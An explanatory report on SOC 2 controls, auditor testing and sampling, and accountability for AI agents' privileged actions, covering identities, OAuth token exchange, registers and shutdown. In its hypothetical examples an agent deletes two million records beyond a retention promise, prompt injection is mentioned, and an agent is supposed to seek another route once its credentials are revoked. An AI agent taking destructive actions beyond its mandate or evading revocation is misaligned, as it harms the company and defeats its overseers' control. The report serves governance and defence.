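Reviewing logs is the best way to catch someone who has proper access but acts without approval, and it is particularly useful for read-only queries, which CC8.1 doesn't cover. Suppose an engineer who is about to join a competitor copies 50 customer records a day. Her access is legitimate, so the quarterly access review won't flag her, and 50 records may be too few to trigger an alert. But a reviewer who sees the same query every day for a month, with no support request to explain it, has good reason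 to ask about it.

Log review can find problems late, and it can only find what the log recorded. If the company reviews activity monthly, a deleted table may have been missing for weeks by the time the reviewer notices. The reviewer also needs enough technical knowledge to recognise a harmful command. Under a CC4.1 point of focus, evaluators should understand what they are evaluating.

The AICPA doesn't specifically require anyone to read administrators' commands at regular intervals. The nearest basis for such a review is the CC7.2 point of focus on unauthorised actions by authorised staff, which a company could also address with automated alerts. EY reports that the 2022 points of focus encourage companies to consider monitoring by the people who do a job and the managers who oversee them, as well as by internal auditors. A manager's review of an administrator's activity would fit that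 description.

METR doesn't list an activity review among its controls. In its description, METR says it monitors "employee activity" but doesn't specify who looks at what, or how often. Its staff may well look through these records informally, but the auditor's opinion doesn't cover that.

### Automated alerts

An alert is a message that software sends when an event matches a rule or crosses a threshold. It can arrive within seconds, so it is the only one of these checks likely to interrupt an attack in progress. Good rules cover events such as a login to the emergency account, a command that deletes a whole table, the creation of a new administrator, and a log that stops receiving entries.

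Alerts miss events their rules don't cover, and they fail when they are badly configured or staff ignore them. In its guidance on network monitoring, the Center for Internet Security (CIS) warns that misconfigured tools often give companies a false sense of security. It adds that companies relying purely on technology get more false positives (alerts about harmless events), and that people need to take part in detection and analysis. An engineer who receives 200 false alerts a night is likely to miss a real one.

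A point of focus under CC7.2 is that management monitors whether its detection tools work. One way to test them is to do something harmless that should trigger an alert, such as creating a dummy administrator account, and measure how long someone takes to respond.

METR relies heavily on automated tools. It has 19 entries under CC7.1 to CC7.4, but several are repeats, leaving 12 different controls. Three of these could help detect a harmful privileged action: an intrusion detection system that continuously monitors the network, a log management tool that identifies events that might affect security, and a monitoring tool that sends alerts when the infrastructure crosses set thresholds. The other nine mostly concern policies, patches, vulnerability scans and incident response.

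How well these tools would catch a misbehaving administrator depends on their rules, which METR doesn't publish in the report. Intrusion detection is most useful against outsiders, and someone quietly reading a table won't cross a threshold on disk space or processor load. The log management tool is the most promising of the three, but the control's wording doesn't specify which events it checks for.

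### Checking that the reviews take place

Reviews can lapse when the person who runs them leaves or when a quarter gets busy. The company's evaluations under CC4.1 should catch this, and CC4.2 requires the company to report any deficiencies promptly to the people who can fix them.

METR's main control for catching skipped reviews is its yearly self-assessment. If staff skipped the access review due in March and did the self-assessment the following January, ten months could pass before anyone noticed. An automatic reminder to a manager when a review is overdue would eliminate most of that delay with little effort. METR may already have one, since it uses Vanta, a compliance platform, but its list of controls doesn't include such a reminder.

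## How do auditors test these controls?

A Type 2 examination covers both the design of a company's controls and their operation, and the auditor examines each in a different way.

### The standards behind the work

Auditors test these controls under the AICPA's attestation standards, which apply when an accountant reports on something that another party is responsible for. Their current structure dates from *Attestation Standards* (2016), which the AICPA has since amended. *Proposed attestation changes* (2026), in the Journal of Accountancy, describes the standards as layers. Section AT-C 105 applies to every attestation engagement, AT-C 205 adds rules for examinations, and further sections cover particular subjects.

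Auditors conduct SOC 2 examinations under sections AT-C 105 and AT-C 205 of the AICPA's attestation standards, because SOC 2 has no section of its own like AT-C 320 for SOC 1. Both sections appear on the title page of the Type 2 report from the travel company ATPI (2025). For advice specific to SOC 2, auditors use an AICPA guide last updated in October 2022. According to Moss Adams' *Unpacking the AICPA's Updated SOC 2 Guide* (2022), the guide offers useful clarifications but is not authoritative. AT-C 105 and AT-C 205 don't set a sample size, and two competent firms can test the same control to different depths.

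### Understanding the system and judging the design

The contents list of the guide's 2018 edition, as reproduced by the bookseller World of Books, roughly shows the order of an auditor's work. The auditor first learns how the system works and assesses the risk that management's claims about it are materially wrong. The auditor then checks management's description, judges the design of the controls and, for a Type 2 report, tests how they operated.

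Suppose a software company makes about 1,200 changes to its production system in a year. Management's written control requires someone other than the author to approve each change before its release.

The auditor usually begins with a walkthrough, in which an engineer traces one recent change from the first request to the live servers. She learns where the company records approvals, which tools can release software, who can override them, and whether there is more than one route into production. Each route may need its own test. *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* (Pierce, 2026) gives the example of a company with three patching processes for different environments, all of which the auditor has to test.

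To judge a control's design, an auditor assumes everyone follows the rule and asks what could still go wrong. For example, the rule might cover the main code repository while engineers also change the database by hand, or four administrators might be able to release code without approval. Either gap could be a design deficiency, and a perfect record of approvals in the main repository wouldn't fix it.

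She also considers the control alongside the company's other controls. CC8.1 covers testing and documentation as well as approval, so this control couldn't meet the criterion alone. The 2018 guide discusses criteria that need several controls together. If each control is necessary, a serious failure in one can leave the criterion unmet even if the others worked.

### Inquiry, observation, inspection and re-performance

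Auditors have four basic ways to test a control. In an inquiry, the auditor asks people what they do. For example, she might ask the head of engineering which people approve changes. In an observation, she watches someone carry out the control. In an inspection, she examines records, such as the approval attached to a change in March. In a re-performance, she carries out the control herself and compares her result with the company's. For example, she might check an approval against the list of people allowed to approve changes and see whether her result matches the release tool's.

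Inquiry is the quickest and weakest method. The head of engineering may believe that colleagues approve every change because nobody has told her about unapproved repairs made overnight. She also has an interest in a good report. Fieldguide, which sells audit software, notes that professional standards require more than inquiry when auditors test whether a control operated. Openlane's *Audit Procedures*, a guide from a compliance software company, likewise says that auditors normally use inquiry to understand a control's design and then corroborate the answers by other means.

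Pierce, a SOC 2 auditor, describes a failure that inquiry would miss. A company's checklist requires staff to close a departing worker's accounts on the last working day. When auditors compare the termination dates with the dates the accounts closed, they find a couple that stayed open for weeks. The forgotten account usually belongs to a contractor or is on a secondary system, such as an old database. Pierce's firm sees this every year and finds more exceptions under CC6.2 than under any other criterion.

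An auditor who tests a control by observation sees only the day of her visit, and people tend to follow the rules while she is watching. So for a control that should have worked 1,200 times over 12 months, she will rely mostly on inspection.

### Getting a complete list of changes

Before the auditor can choose changes to inspect, she needs the population, meaning the complete list of production changes in the period. The company supplies this list, and its source can predetermine the result. If the company exports only approved change tickets, the auditor could inspect all of them and never find an unapproved change. She needs a list of what reached production, preferably from the tool that releases the software, so she can then look for each change's approval.

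She also has to check that the list is complete. Suppose the company sends a list of 1,200 changes from its code-hosting service. She can:

- read the query that produced the list, to see whether it left out a repository or began on the wrong date;
- watch an employee run the query again and compare the totals;
- compare the list with the release tool's own log;
- pick a few changes from the live servers and look for them on the list.

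Say a query returns 1,200 changes, but the release log has 1,240 entries. The auditor asks about the other 40 and learns that 25 are automatic rollbacks and 15 are urgent repairs that engineers made through a separate repository, which the query had left out. She adds the 15 repairs to the population and might well inspect all of them, because people are more likely to skip an approval in an emergency.

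Since 2022, auditors have paid more attention to whether the evidence a company supplies is complete and accurate. Vinnie Minosky, a manager at the audit firm Schellman, explains in *A Breakdown of the Latest SOC 2 Guidance Revisions (October 2022)* (2023) that the revised guide covers how auditors can establish this. Companies can expect auditors to ask how they generated a file and to check that nobody altered it afterwards. A direct export is therefore better evidence than a spreadsheet edited by hand.

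### Drawing the sample

Inspecting all 1,215 changes by hand would take weeks, so the auditor takes a sample. She should choose the items herself, normally with a random number generator, because an engineer asked for "25 good examples" will pick changes that were handled correctly. The sample should also cover the whole period, since one drawn only from November and December would miss a lapse in July.

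Auditing firms use customary sample sizes, which they took largely from financial audits. These sizes vary between firms, and auditors use larger samples when the risk is greater.

| How often the control operates | Times in a year | Customary sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly | 1 | 1 |
| Quarterly | 4 | 2 |
| Monthly | 12 | 2 to 5 |
| Weekly | 52 | 5 to 15 |
| Every working day | About 250 | 20 to 40 |
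| Several times a day | More than 250 | 25 to 60 |

Pierce uses a sample of 25 leavers in a mock test, and 25 is also a common choice for production changes.

Some controls operate very few times in a short audit period. ATPI's report covers three months, from 1 December 2024 to 28 February 2025, and a quarterly review would normally happen once in that time. Pierce notes that the AICPA allows a three-month Type 2 report but doubts that it is worth much more than a Type 1. Pierce's firm recommends at least six months.

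### Inspecting each change

For each change in the sample, the auditor identifies the author and the approver, and compares the time of the approval with the time of the release. She also checks that the approved version is the one that went live. Four of the 25 records might look like this:

| Change | Author | Approver | Approval | Release | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113 | Ana | Ben | 4 Feb, 10:12 | 4 Feb, 11:30 | Pass |
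| 468 | Chen | Ana | 9 May, 15:40 | 9 May, 15:55 | Deviation: Chen altered the code at 15:48 |
| 702 | Ben | Dana | 21 July, 09:20 | 21 July, 02:14 | Deviation: release came seven hours before approval |
| 1031 | Dana | Chen | 2 Nov, 14:05 | 3 Nov, 09:00 | Pass |

All four would have passed a quick check for a second person's name. Ana approved change 468 but never saw the lines Chen added eight minutes later.

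Change 702 was an urgent repair made during the night. If management's description included a separate emergency process with approval the next morning, the auditor would test the change against that process and might well pass it. But this company's description says that someone approves *every* change before release, so she has to test the change against that. If an engineer says a colleague approved something over the phone and nobody recorded it, she will normally count that as a deviation too, because her only evidence is the engineer's word.

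### What a clean sample can prove

Now suppose the auditor had inspected 25 changes and found nothing wrong. How likely is that result if the control often failed?

Say that 5 per cent of all the changes, about 60, lacked a proper approval. Each randomly chosen change then has a 95 per cent chance of passing. The chance that all 25 pass is 0.95 multiplied by itself 25 times:

0.95^25 ≈ 0.28

Even with about 60 bad changes in the year, the auditor has a 28 per cent chance of finding none of them. To bring that below 5 per cent, she needs to sample 59 changes, the smallest *n* for which 0.95^*n* is less than 0.05.

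| Share of changes that failed | Chance that 25 items all pass | Chance that 59 items all pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 78% | 55% |
| 5% | 28% | 5% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 0.4% | Almost nil |

(These figures treat the population as very large. For 1,215 changes, the exact answers are slightly lower.)

If all 25 sampled changes pass, the auditor can be 90 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 9 per cent. In this company, 9 per cent would be more than 100 changes. Testing 25 changes is a good way to catch a control that people routinely ignore, but a fairly poor way to distinguish an excellent control from a mediocre one.

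Sampling is very unlikely to find a single bad act. If one engineer slipped one malicious change into production during the year, a random sample of 25 from 1,215 changes would have about a 2 per cent chance of including it. The company has to rely on its own alerts and log reviews to catch such a change.

Testing 25 items is defensible because auditors also judge the control's design, walk through the process and test related controls, and because they offer only reasonable assurance. Reports often omit the sample size when the auditor found no deviations, so readers may not know whether the auditor tested 25 items or 60.

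### Testing a control that software applies

Many companies set their code-hosting service to automatically reject any change that a second person hasn't approved. An auditor can often test such a control once, because the software applies the same rule to every change unless someone alters its settings. Fieldguide makes this point about high-volume systems, where a test of the automated control covers every transaction.

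The auditor inspects the setting, then watches an engineer try to release their own change without approval, which the service should reject. The auditor also watches the service accept a change that a colleague has approved, which shows that it checks for approval rather than blocking every change.

But that shows only what the tool did on one day, say in December. To extend the conclusion back to January, the auditor needs evidence that the setting stayed the same. She checks who could change it, how the company controls such changes and what the service's log records. If the log shows that an administrator switched the rule off on 3 June and back on two days later, she can't rely on the automated control for those two days, so she would inspect the changes released then. If the log goes back only 90 days, she may have to sample changes from the earlier months as though the control were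 manual.

Auditors need to check exemptions just as carefully, because some tools let administrators bypass the rule. Some tools also apply the rule separately to each repository, so a successful test on one of 30 repositories shows little about the other 29 unless a single central setting governs them all.

Compliance software can collect these settings automatically, which saves time. But KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* warns that the software may confirm that a control exists without showing that it works for the company's particular risks.

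### Testing reviews and emergency controls

An automated approval rule either blocks a change or lets it through, but a manager's review is harder to test because her signature doesn't show whether she examined the change. According to KSM, an accounting firm, the 2022 guide lists what auditors need to understand about the design of review controls and suggests how much to test them. Schellman tells companies to expect questions about who performed the review, what the reviewer considered, what would have prompted a closer look and how the company resolved anything the reviewer found.

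To test a quarterly review of administrators' access, an auditor could choose two quarters and ask for more evidence than the signed list. She might pick ten accounts, compare them with the staff directory and decide for herself which ones should have been removed. If the manager approved access for two former employees, the review took place on schedule but failed to catch them. If the manager marked six accounts for removal, the auditor can check that someone removed them.

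Some controls never need to operate during the audit period. For example, if nobody used a company's emergency administrator account all year, there is no use of it to review. The auditor should confirm this from the logs rather than accept the company's word. Schellman explains that the revised guide covers how to report a control that did not operate and how that could affect the auditor's opinion. Readers should treat such a control as untested.

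Controls can also change during the period. If the company moved to a new release tool in July, the auditor may need two populations and two samples, one for each tool. The 2018 guide therefore includes a passage on testing superseded controls. A company that replaces a weak control in November still has to account for the previous ten months.

### From a deviation to the opinion

After finding a deviation, the auditor tries to learn its cause, because that determines what she should test next. In the sample above, two of the 25 changes failed, or 8 per cent, and their causes were quite different.

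Chen was able to alter change 468 after its approval because the tool did not cancel the approval when he added new code. The same thing could have happened to any change in the year. Inspecting another 25 at random would be inefficient, since the company can search its records for every change edited after approval. If the search finds 70, the auditor has a nearly complete count, and the problem is much worse than one deviation suggested.

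Change 702 went through without approval because the only engineer on duty had no colleague awake to approve his repair. The auditor might inspect all the releases made at night. If the others have approvals, she has some reason to treat the lapse as isolated.

When an auditor finds a deviation, sometimes the right response is to test a larger sample. With one deviation in 25 items, she can be 90 per cent confident only that the true deviation rate is below about 15 per cent. If another 25 items all pass, that limit falls to roughly 8 per cent. The first deviation still counts, though, and she shouldn't keep sampling until the rate looks acceptable.

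The auditor then reports the deviation, which SOC 2 reports usually call an exception, beside the test that found it. In Pierce's mock entry, which shows the usual level of detail, the control required the company to remove access to production within one business day of an employee's departure. For two of the 25 leavers sampled, the company removed access after 9 and 16 days. A customer can see from this how long the accounts stayed open, which she couldn't from "two exceptions noted" alone. An older interpretation on the website of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of company auditors, also called for service auditors to report the causes of exceptions and the progress of any corrections, where they had established them.

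Management can respond in a separate section at the end of the report, perhaps by promising to fix the tool, but Pierce points out that the auditor gives no opinion on that section. A promised fix may reassure customers about next year, but it doesn't change what happened during the audit period.

The exception's effect on the opinion depends on whether the company still met the criterion. The AICPA sets no failure rate at which an auditor must qualify her opinion. She considers how many changes failed the test, what harm they could have caused and whether anything else would have caught a harmful one. Five unapproved spelling corrections on a help page may matter less than one unapproved change that exposed every customer's records.

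A compensating control, meaning another control that addresses the same risk, can change the auditor's conclusion. Suppose the head of engineering receives a report each morning of every release without a valid approval, and reviews the code in each one. If the report covers late edits as well as missing approvals, she would have caught both deviations within a day. The auditor can count this in the company's favour, but must first test that the reports were complete, that the reviews took place throughout the year and that the head of engineering looked at changes 468 and 702. If the company introduced the morning report only after the auditor found the problem, it can't compensate for the earlier failures.

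If the morning review worked, the auditor would probably report two exceptions and still give an unmodified opinion. If there were no review and nine of the 25 changes lacked approval, she would have a strong case for a qualified opinion, which would state that the controls met the criteria except for the authorisation and approval of changes under CC8.1. A customer who reads only the opinion will miss any exceptions listed under an unmodified one. Pierce says most reports carry an unmodified opinion, and that many of those still contain a few exceptions.

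### What the 2026 proposal would change about evidence

In February 2026, the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board proposed revisions to AT-C 105 and AT-C 205, in a project separate from the proposed new SOC 2 criteria. The board received 23 responses by the comment deadline of 30 June, according to the AICPA's *Summary of comments on proposed SSAEs on attest and sustainability* (2026). If the board adopts the revisions, they will apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 June 2029.

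The board wants examinations to follow the same approach to evidence as audits of financial statements, since both offer reasonable assurance. *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026) explains that an auditor would evaluate whether information is precise and detailed enough for her purposes and would need evidence that it is accurate and complete. Under AT-C 205, a careful SOC 2 auditor already judges the reliability of information the company produces, so she would check the list of 1,200 changes in much the same way as before. The revision would make it harder for an auditor to accept such lists without question.

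The proposed rules on risk could change the auditor's work more. The board wants a more robust risk assessment, including of fraud. When examining whether controls operated effectively, the auditor would assess each control's risk in relation to its underlying objective. For the approval rule, she might ask how an engineer could deliberately get around it, perhaps by using a colleague's account, and then look for approvals that came from the computer of the engineer who wrote the change. The proposal also covers using information that someone else has already reported on, which could plausibly include a cloud host's SOC 2 report.

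The US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026), which writes the standards for government auditing, agreed with the approach to evidence in AT-C 205 and with the closer match to financial audits. It asked the board to plan for updating the attestation standards whenever the financial audit standards change, because auditors' practices could otherwise diverge again. It also pointed out that a sentence about professional scepticism, the questioning attitude an auditor should bring to evidence, contains neither "should" nor "must", so auditors may not know how binding it is. GAO's main objections were about when an auditor may withdraw from an engagement and how much work a review of sustainability information should involve.

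The accounting firm RSM "strongly" agreed with the alignment in its completed copy of the AICPA's *Response Template for Exposure Draft of Proposed SSAE* (2026). RSM said auditors would no longer need to consult the AICPA's other professional standards for guidance, which the Journal of Accountancy writers say auditors often do now. Bright Defense, a security company, suggests in *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* that SOC 2 auditors may examine the quality and completeness of evidence more closely. It sensibly advises companies to treat this as preparation for a possible change, not as a current obligation.

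## Who is accountable when an AI agent acts?

An auditor testing a production change checks the names of the people who wrote and approved it. If an AI agent made the change, the name in the log depends on how the company gave the agent access. It might belong to an engineer who wasn't working at the time, to an account that several programs share, or to the agent itself.

### Three ways to give an agent access

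Suppose the agent that clears old session records at 2 a.m. uses a 90-day cut-off, but the company has promised a bank that it will keep those records for a year. By morning two million records are gone, and the head of engineering opens the database log to find out who deleted them.

| How the agent got in | Name in the log at 02:07 | What she still doesn't know | Criteria in doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
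| With an engineer's own login | ana | Whether Ana, her agent or a thief did it | CC6.1, CC6.2, CC6.3 |
| Through a shared service account | svc-ops | Which of the programs using the account did it | CC6.3, CC7.3 |
| With an identity of its own | db-maintenance-agent | Who answers for the agent | CC1.5, if nobody does |

A borrowed login usually starts as a convenience. Ana wants the agent working by the afternoon, so she gives it a key created under her own account. The agent needs access to only one table, but it can now do everything Ana can, and the company never registered it as a new user. The log is also misleading because it attributes the agent's actions to Ana. If the agent deletes something, Ana may honestly deny having done it. An engineer who did delete something could also blame her agent, and the log could not be used to disprove it.

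Agents may often use people's logins. In the Japanese article *AIエージェントでSOC 2のアクセス管理に盲点*, Mimura (三村, 2026) draws on surveys by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and reports that 68 per cent of respondents could not distinguish agents' actions from people's. That figure depends on what respondents know about their own logs. Some may have logs that lack the information, while others may never have looked for it.

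A shared service account at least doesn't attribute an agent's actions to an engineer who didn't take them. But if a backup job, a deployment tool and three agents all use svc-ops, the account needs the combined permissions of all five, which is hard to reconcile with least privilege. McGladrey (2026) warns in *How AI Agents Impact SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* that auditors may question who initiated and approved an action when the log shows only a shared account or a tool's name. And if the head of engineering disables the account to stop an agent, she also stops the backups.

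If each agent has its own identity, she knows within a minute which one deleted the records, and she can cut it off without affecting anything else. She still needs a record of who is responsible for that agent.

A poor log entry doesn't prove that the company failed a criterion. The platform that runs the agent may have its own record of the tool call at 02:07, and staff could match that to the database log. But they would have to do this for every doubtful entry, and an auditor would want to know that the platform's record was complete.

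### Must every privileged action trace to a person?

McGladrey, a former chief information security officer, also predicts that auditors will often object when nobody asked for an action, on the ground that SOC 2 requires a privileged action to trace back to "an accountable individual" rather than an agent or a generic system account. The article appeared on the blog of Teleport, which sells software for controlling access to infrastructure, and it cites no auditor or survey for this claim. Auditors could plausibly ask who is accountable, but the claim overstates what the SOC 2 criteria require.

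Waxell, another vendor, which sells software for governing agents, repeated the claim in an even stronger form on its website. Kelly's *SOC 2 for AI Agents*, published there, quotes McGladrey and states that CC6.3 "requires privileged actions traced to an accountable individual". CC6.3 deals with who gets access and does not require a company to trace actions to an individual afterwards.

Other parts of the AICPA's text provide for software having its own access. The CC6.1 point of focus on authenticating persons, infrastructure and software is headed "Identifies and Authenticates Users", so the AICPA evidently counts software as a user. The current text under CC6.2 calls for authorisation before the company creates credentials of any type for individuals, systems or software (reproduced in Cloudaware's *CC6.2-1 Creates Access Credentials to Protected Information Assets*). An agent with its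 own approved account fits this wording well.

The CC6.1 point of focus doesn't require each program to have a unique identity, and the common criteria don't explicitly ban shared accounts. A SOC 2 auditor who objects to svc-ops therefore has to argue from its effects, such as excessive permissions or an inconclusive investigation. NIST's catalogue is stricter. In the wording that the security company Tenable reproduces, a system "uniquely identifies and authenticates" users or the processes acting on their behalf, and organisations may need to identify the individuals behind a shared privileged account.

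CC1.5, a criterion the article doesn't mention, provides the best support for McGladrey. It requires a company to hold "individuals accountable for their internal control responsibilities". Its points of focus cover performance measures, rewards, discipline and excessive pressure at work, none of which makes sense for a program. A company can switch off an agent or change its instructions, but it can't discipline it as it would an employee. A point of focus under CC5.3 makes the managers of the business unit where the risk lies, or other designated staff, responsible for controls.

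"Internal control responsibilities" is a narrower phrase than "privileged actions", however. Ana's responsibilities might be to set the agent's permissions, read its nightly summary and stop it if it goes wrong. CC1.5 requires the company to hold her accountable for those duties. It doesn't require that Ana or anyone else requested the 02:07 deletion. Companies have run backup jobs this way for decades, with an engineer accountable for failures even though nobody requests each backup.

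Unlike a backup script, which does what its author wrote, the agent picked the 90-day cut-off itself, so Ana can truthfully say she didn't choose it. But somebody decided to let the agent choose. If Ana let it delete session records of any age, she is accountable for that permission and for not telling the agent about the bank. If her manager approved the permission knowing about the contract, he shares the responsibility.

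The criteria therefore support a more modest rule than McGladrey's, that software may act as long as a person is accountable for what it does. A company meets that rule if it can trace a log entry to one agent, and that agent to an owner with real duties. Some auditors may still ask for a human request behind each action. *The Growing Challenge of Auditing Agentic AI*, from ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, lists accountability for autonomous actions among the questions auditors are still working out.

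### A token that names both the user and the agent

Many agents work at a person's request, and a log entry can then name both the person and the agent. These agents usually get access through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to a service without sharing a password. The program receives a token, which it presents to the service as proof of permission. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693), an extension published by the Internet Engineering Task Force in 2020, includes a standard way for a token to name both a user and whoever is acting for her.

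Say that Ana asks an agent, at five past two in the afternoon, to delete session records more than a year old:

1. The agent already holds a token that the company's login service issued when Ana signed in.
2. It sends this token to the login service along with a credential of its own, and asks for access to the session records.
3. The login service checks both, and checks that the company's rules allow this agent to act for Ana.
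4. The login service issues a new token for the production database alone.
5. The agent presents the new token with its command.

Inside, the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login-service",
  "aud": "production-database",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "db-maintenance-agent" },
  "scope": "sessions:read sessions:delete",
  "iat": 1796479500,
  "exp": 1796479800
}
```

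The first two lines name the service that issued the token and the system that should accept it. "Sub" (subject) is the user, and "act" (actor) is the agent. The scope lists what the agent may do. The last two numbers are the issue and expiry times, in seconds since the start of 1970. They are 300 apart, so the token lasts five minutes. The login service signs the token so the database can detect any alteration.

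Ana can change every table in the database, but this token lets the agent change only one. If the agent misunderstood her and tried to delete orders, the database should reject the command. The token expires after five minutes, so a stolen copy soon becomes useless. The time limit does little against the agent's own mistakes, because deleting two million records may take only a few seconds.

A company can use token exchange and still end up with a misleading log, because RFC 8693 also allows tokens without the "act" line. The RFC calls this impersonation, and it makes the agent indistinguishable from the user. An auditor who hears that the company "uses OAuth" should therefore ask to see a token. She should also check what the database records, since many databases log only the account that connected. The company may need a gateway in front of the database that reads the names of both the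 user and the agent and logs them.

Even a good token shows only that the agent had permission to act for Ana within certain limits, not that she wanted this deletion. The token would look the same if the agent had misread her request or followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in a document (prompt injection).

The arrangement also works poorly for the agent that runs at 2 a.m., because no user has asked it for anything. The company could store a long-lived token from Ana and exchange it every night, but the log would list her as the requester of work she knew nothing about. The log is more accurate if the agent acts under its own name, with no user in the token, and the company records Ana elsewhere as the agent's owner.

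### When one agent calls another

Agents increasingly pass work to other agents. Ana might ask a planning agent to free up disk space, and the planning agent might call a clean-up agent to delete the records. RFC 8693 handles this by nesting one actor inside another:

```json
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "cleanup-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "planning-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the one acting now, so the clean-up agent is deleting records for Ana after the planning agent called it. Under the standard, the database must consider only the user and the current actor when deciding whether to allow the command. Earlier actors are listed for information, so the planning agent's name would help an investigator the next morning but wouldn't restrict the deletion.

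Permissions should narrow at each step. Even if the planning agent can read the whole database, the clean-up agent needs only the session records. RFC 8693 suggests limiting a token's scope and lifetime to reduce abuse, but the company has to set up its login service to apply those limits. It is easier for the planning agent to hand over its own token, but the log then attributes the clean-up agent's deletions to the planning agent, the same problem as when Ana's login was borrowed.

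Chains of agents also often cross several systems. According to PwC's *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, audit trails fragment because each platform records only its own part of the chain. PwC recommends central logging and a shared identifier that follows the work from start to finish. In the example, the planning agent would attach a reference number to Ana's request, and every later call would include it.

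The two agents may also have different owners. If Ben's team runs the clean-up agent, he and Ana could each reasonably blame the other for the lost records. The company should decide beforehand who is responsible for what, perhaps making Ben answerable for what the clean-up agent can delete and Ana for what her agent asks it to do. A point of focus under CC1.3 supports this in general terms, since it describes management delegating authority and defining responsibilities.

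In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose extending OAuth and the related login standard OpenID Connect with credentials specific to agents, so that a service can tell whom an agent represents and what that person allowed it to do. They also suggest translating permissions written in ordinary language into access rules that others can audit. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, argues in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) that agents should act with explicitly delegated authority instead of impersonating users.

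The US government's work is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes the proposed project as an attempt to adapt existing identity and access management to agents. NIST (2026) asked for comments by 2 April on what problems agents bring that other software doesn't, and which standards and technologies organisations use for agents. It also asked about auditing and non-repudiation, which means having evidence strong enough that a party can't credibly deny an action later.

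The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session description by one of the paper's authors. But it is a concept paper with questions for respondents, not a standard, so a vendor that cites it to advertise an agent product as meeting "NIST's agent identity requirements" is claiming too much.

### Registering an agent and giving it an owner

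Tokens and logs identify the agent, but the company needs a register to connect it to a person. An entry for the night-time agent might read:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Name | db-maintenance-agent |
| Purpose | Stop the production database running out of disk space |
| Owner | Ana, with Ben as deputy |
| Approval | Dana, who is responsible for the database, on 3 March |
| Credentials | Its own account, with tokens that last five minutes |
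| Permissions | Read table sizes; delete session records more than a year old |
| Next review | 30 June |
| End date | 31 December, unless Dana renews it |

The SOC 2 criteria don't require such a register, but it is a convenient way for a company to show that it registers and authorises software before giving it credentials. CIS's *Establish and Maintain an Inventory of Service Accounts* says the inventory must list at least each account's owning department, purpose and review date. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* recommends a central inventory that identifies each agent's ownership, and advises companies to treat agents as privileged actors that people can interrupt or shut down. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026), an opinion article by an engineer at Capital One, asks for a named owner, an approval record and a list of the agent's credentials.

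CIS accepts a department as the owner, while Goli calls for a named person. A department can provide cover when someone leaves or is on holiday, but its members may each assume that someone else is reading the agent's summaries. A named owner with a deputy avoids both problems. The owner also needs the knowledge and authority to do the job. A CC5.3 point of focus describes controls performed by competent staff "with sufficient authority", and a junior engineer who isn't allowed to switch off the agents she owns would not fit that description.

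A company can register only the agents it knows about. According to Mimura, an employee can easily introduce an unregisteredagent by clicking "Allow" on an OAuth screen, pasting a key into a settings file, or connecting an outside tool server. Nobody requests a new account because, strictly speaking, nobody has created one. PwC adds that business staff build agents with low-code tools, which need little or no programming, and that the IT department may not know about these agents.

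Mimura reports that 82 per cent of those surveyed had discovered agents they hadn't known about. The figure counts a company that found one abandoned experiment the same as one that found 50 agents with access to production, so it is better evidence that registers are incomplete than that the missing agents are dangerous. Mimura's article also draws on arguments from a sponsored piece by Token Security, a security company with a commercial interest in the problem, but it doesn't treat SOC 2 as obsolete. Mimura sees the difficulty as whether companies keep their own definitions of what they manage up to date.

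To find unregistered agents, a company can list the OAuth permissions its staff have granted, search its code and settings for keys, and look for accounts that act faster than a person could or at hours when their owners are asleep. The last check would reveal Ana's borrowed login.

### Reviewing an agent's access

Some companies already include accounts used by software in their access reviews. GitLab's *Access Review Procedure* requires staff to review human and service accounts at least every six months on systems covered by the payment card standard, and to check those systems for inactive accounts every quarter. CIS recommends reviewing service accounts at least quarterly.

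The reviewer needs to ask more about an agent than about a colleague. She can check whether the agent's owner still works at the company in the same job, whether the agent has used all its permissions since the last review, and whether anyone has connected it to new tools. If an agent has had permission to delete records for six months but has only listed tables, it probably doesn't need that permission. She should also compare the agent's actual permissions with the register. As Goli points out, a policy of least privilege doesn't prove that the agent had least privilege when an incident happened.

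ISACA raises the harder case of identities that a system creates and destroys within minutes. If a platform starts a new agent for each support ticket, it might create 500 identities in a day and have none left by evening. A quarterly list of accounts would miss them all. The company could instead review the template the platform uses to create them, including its permissions and owner, and log every identity the platform creates. The template's owner would then be accountable for all 500 identities.

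### Removing an agent

An agent can easily keep running after the person who set it up leaves. When Ana resigns, the company closes her account, but the key she pasted into a settings file may belong to a different service and keep working. Mimura treats this as a problem under CC6.3 and recommends retiring the agent, its OAuth permissions and its keys together. According to Cloudaware's *CC6.2 Prior to issuing system credentials and granting system access*, the current points of focus under CC6.2 include preventing the use of credentials that are no longer valid.

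If the agent instead runs on Ana's own login, closing her account stops it, and the company may not notice until the disk fills up a week later. An administrator under pressure might then reopen her account even though she has left. If the agent has its own identity, the company can transfer the agent to Ben before Ana's last day without changing its credentials, provided she never had a copy of them.

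Goli recommends a tested procedure for halting an agent, revoking its credentials and cancelling its queued actions. Deleting the agent's entry in the register is not enough to shut it down. The order of the steps matters because an agent that is still running when staff revoke its database credentials may look for another way to finish its task.

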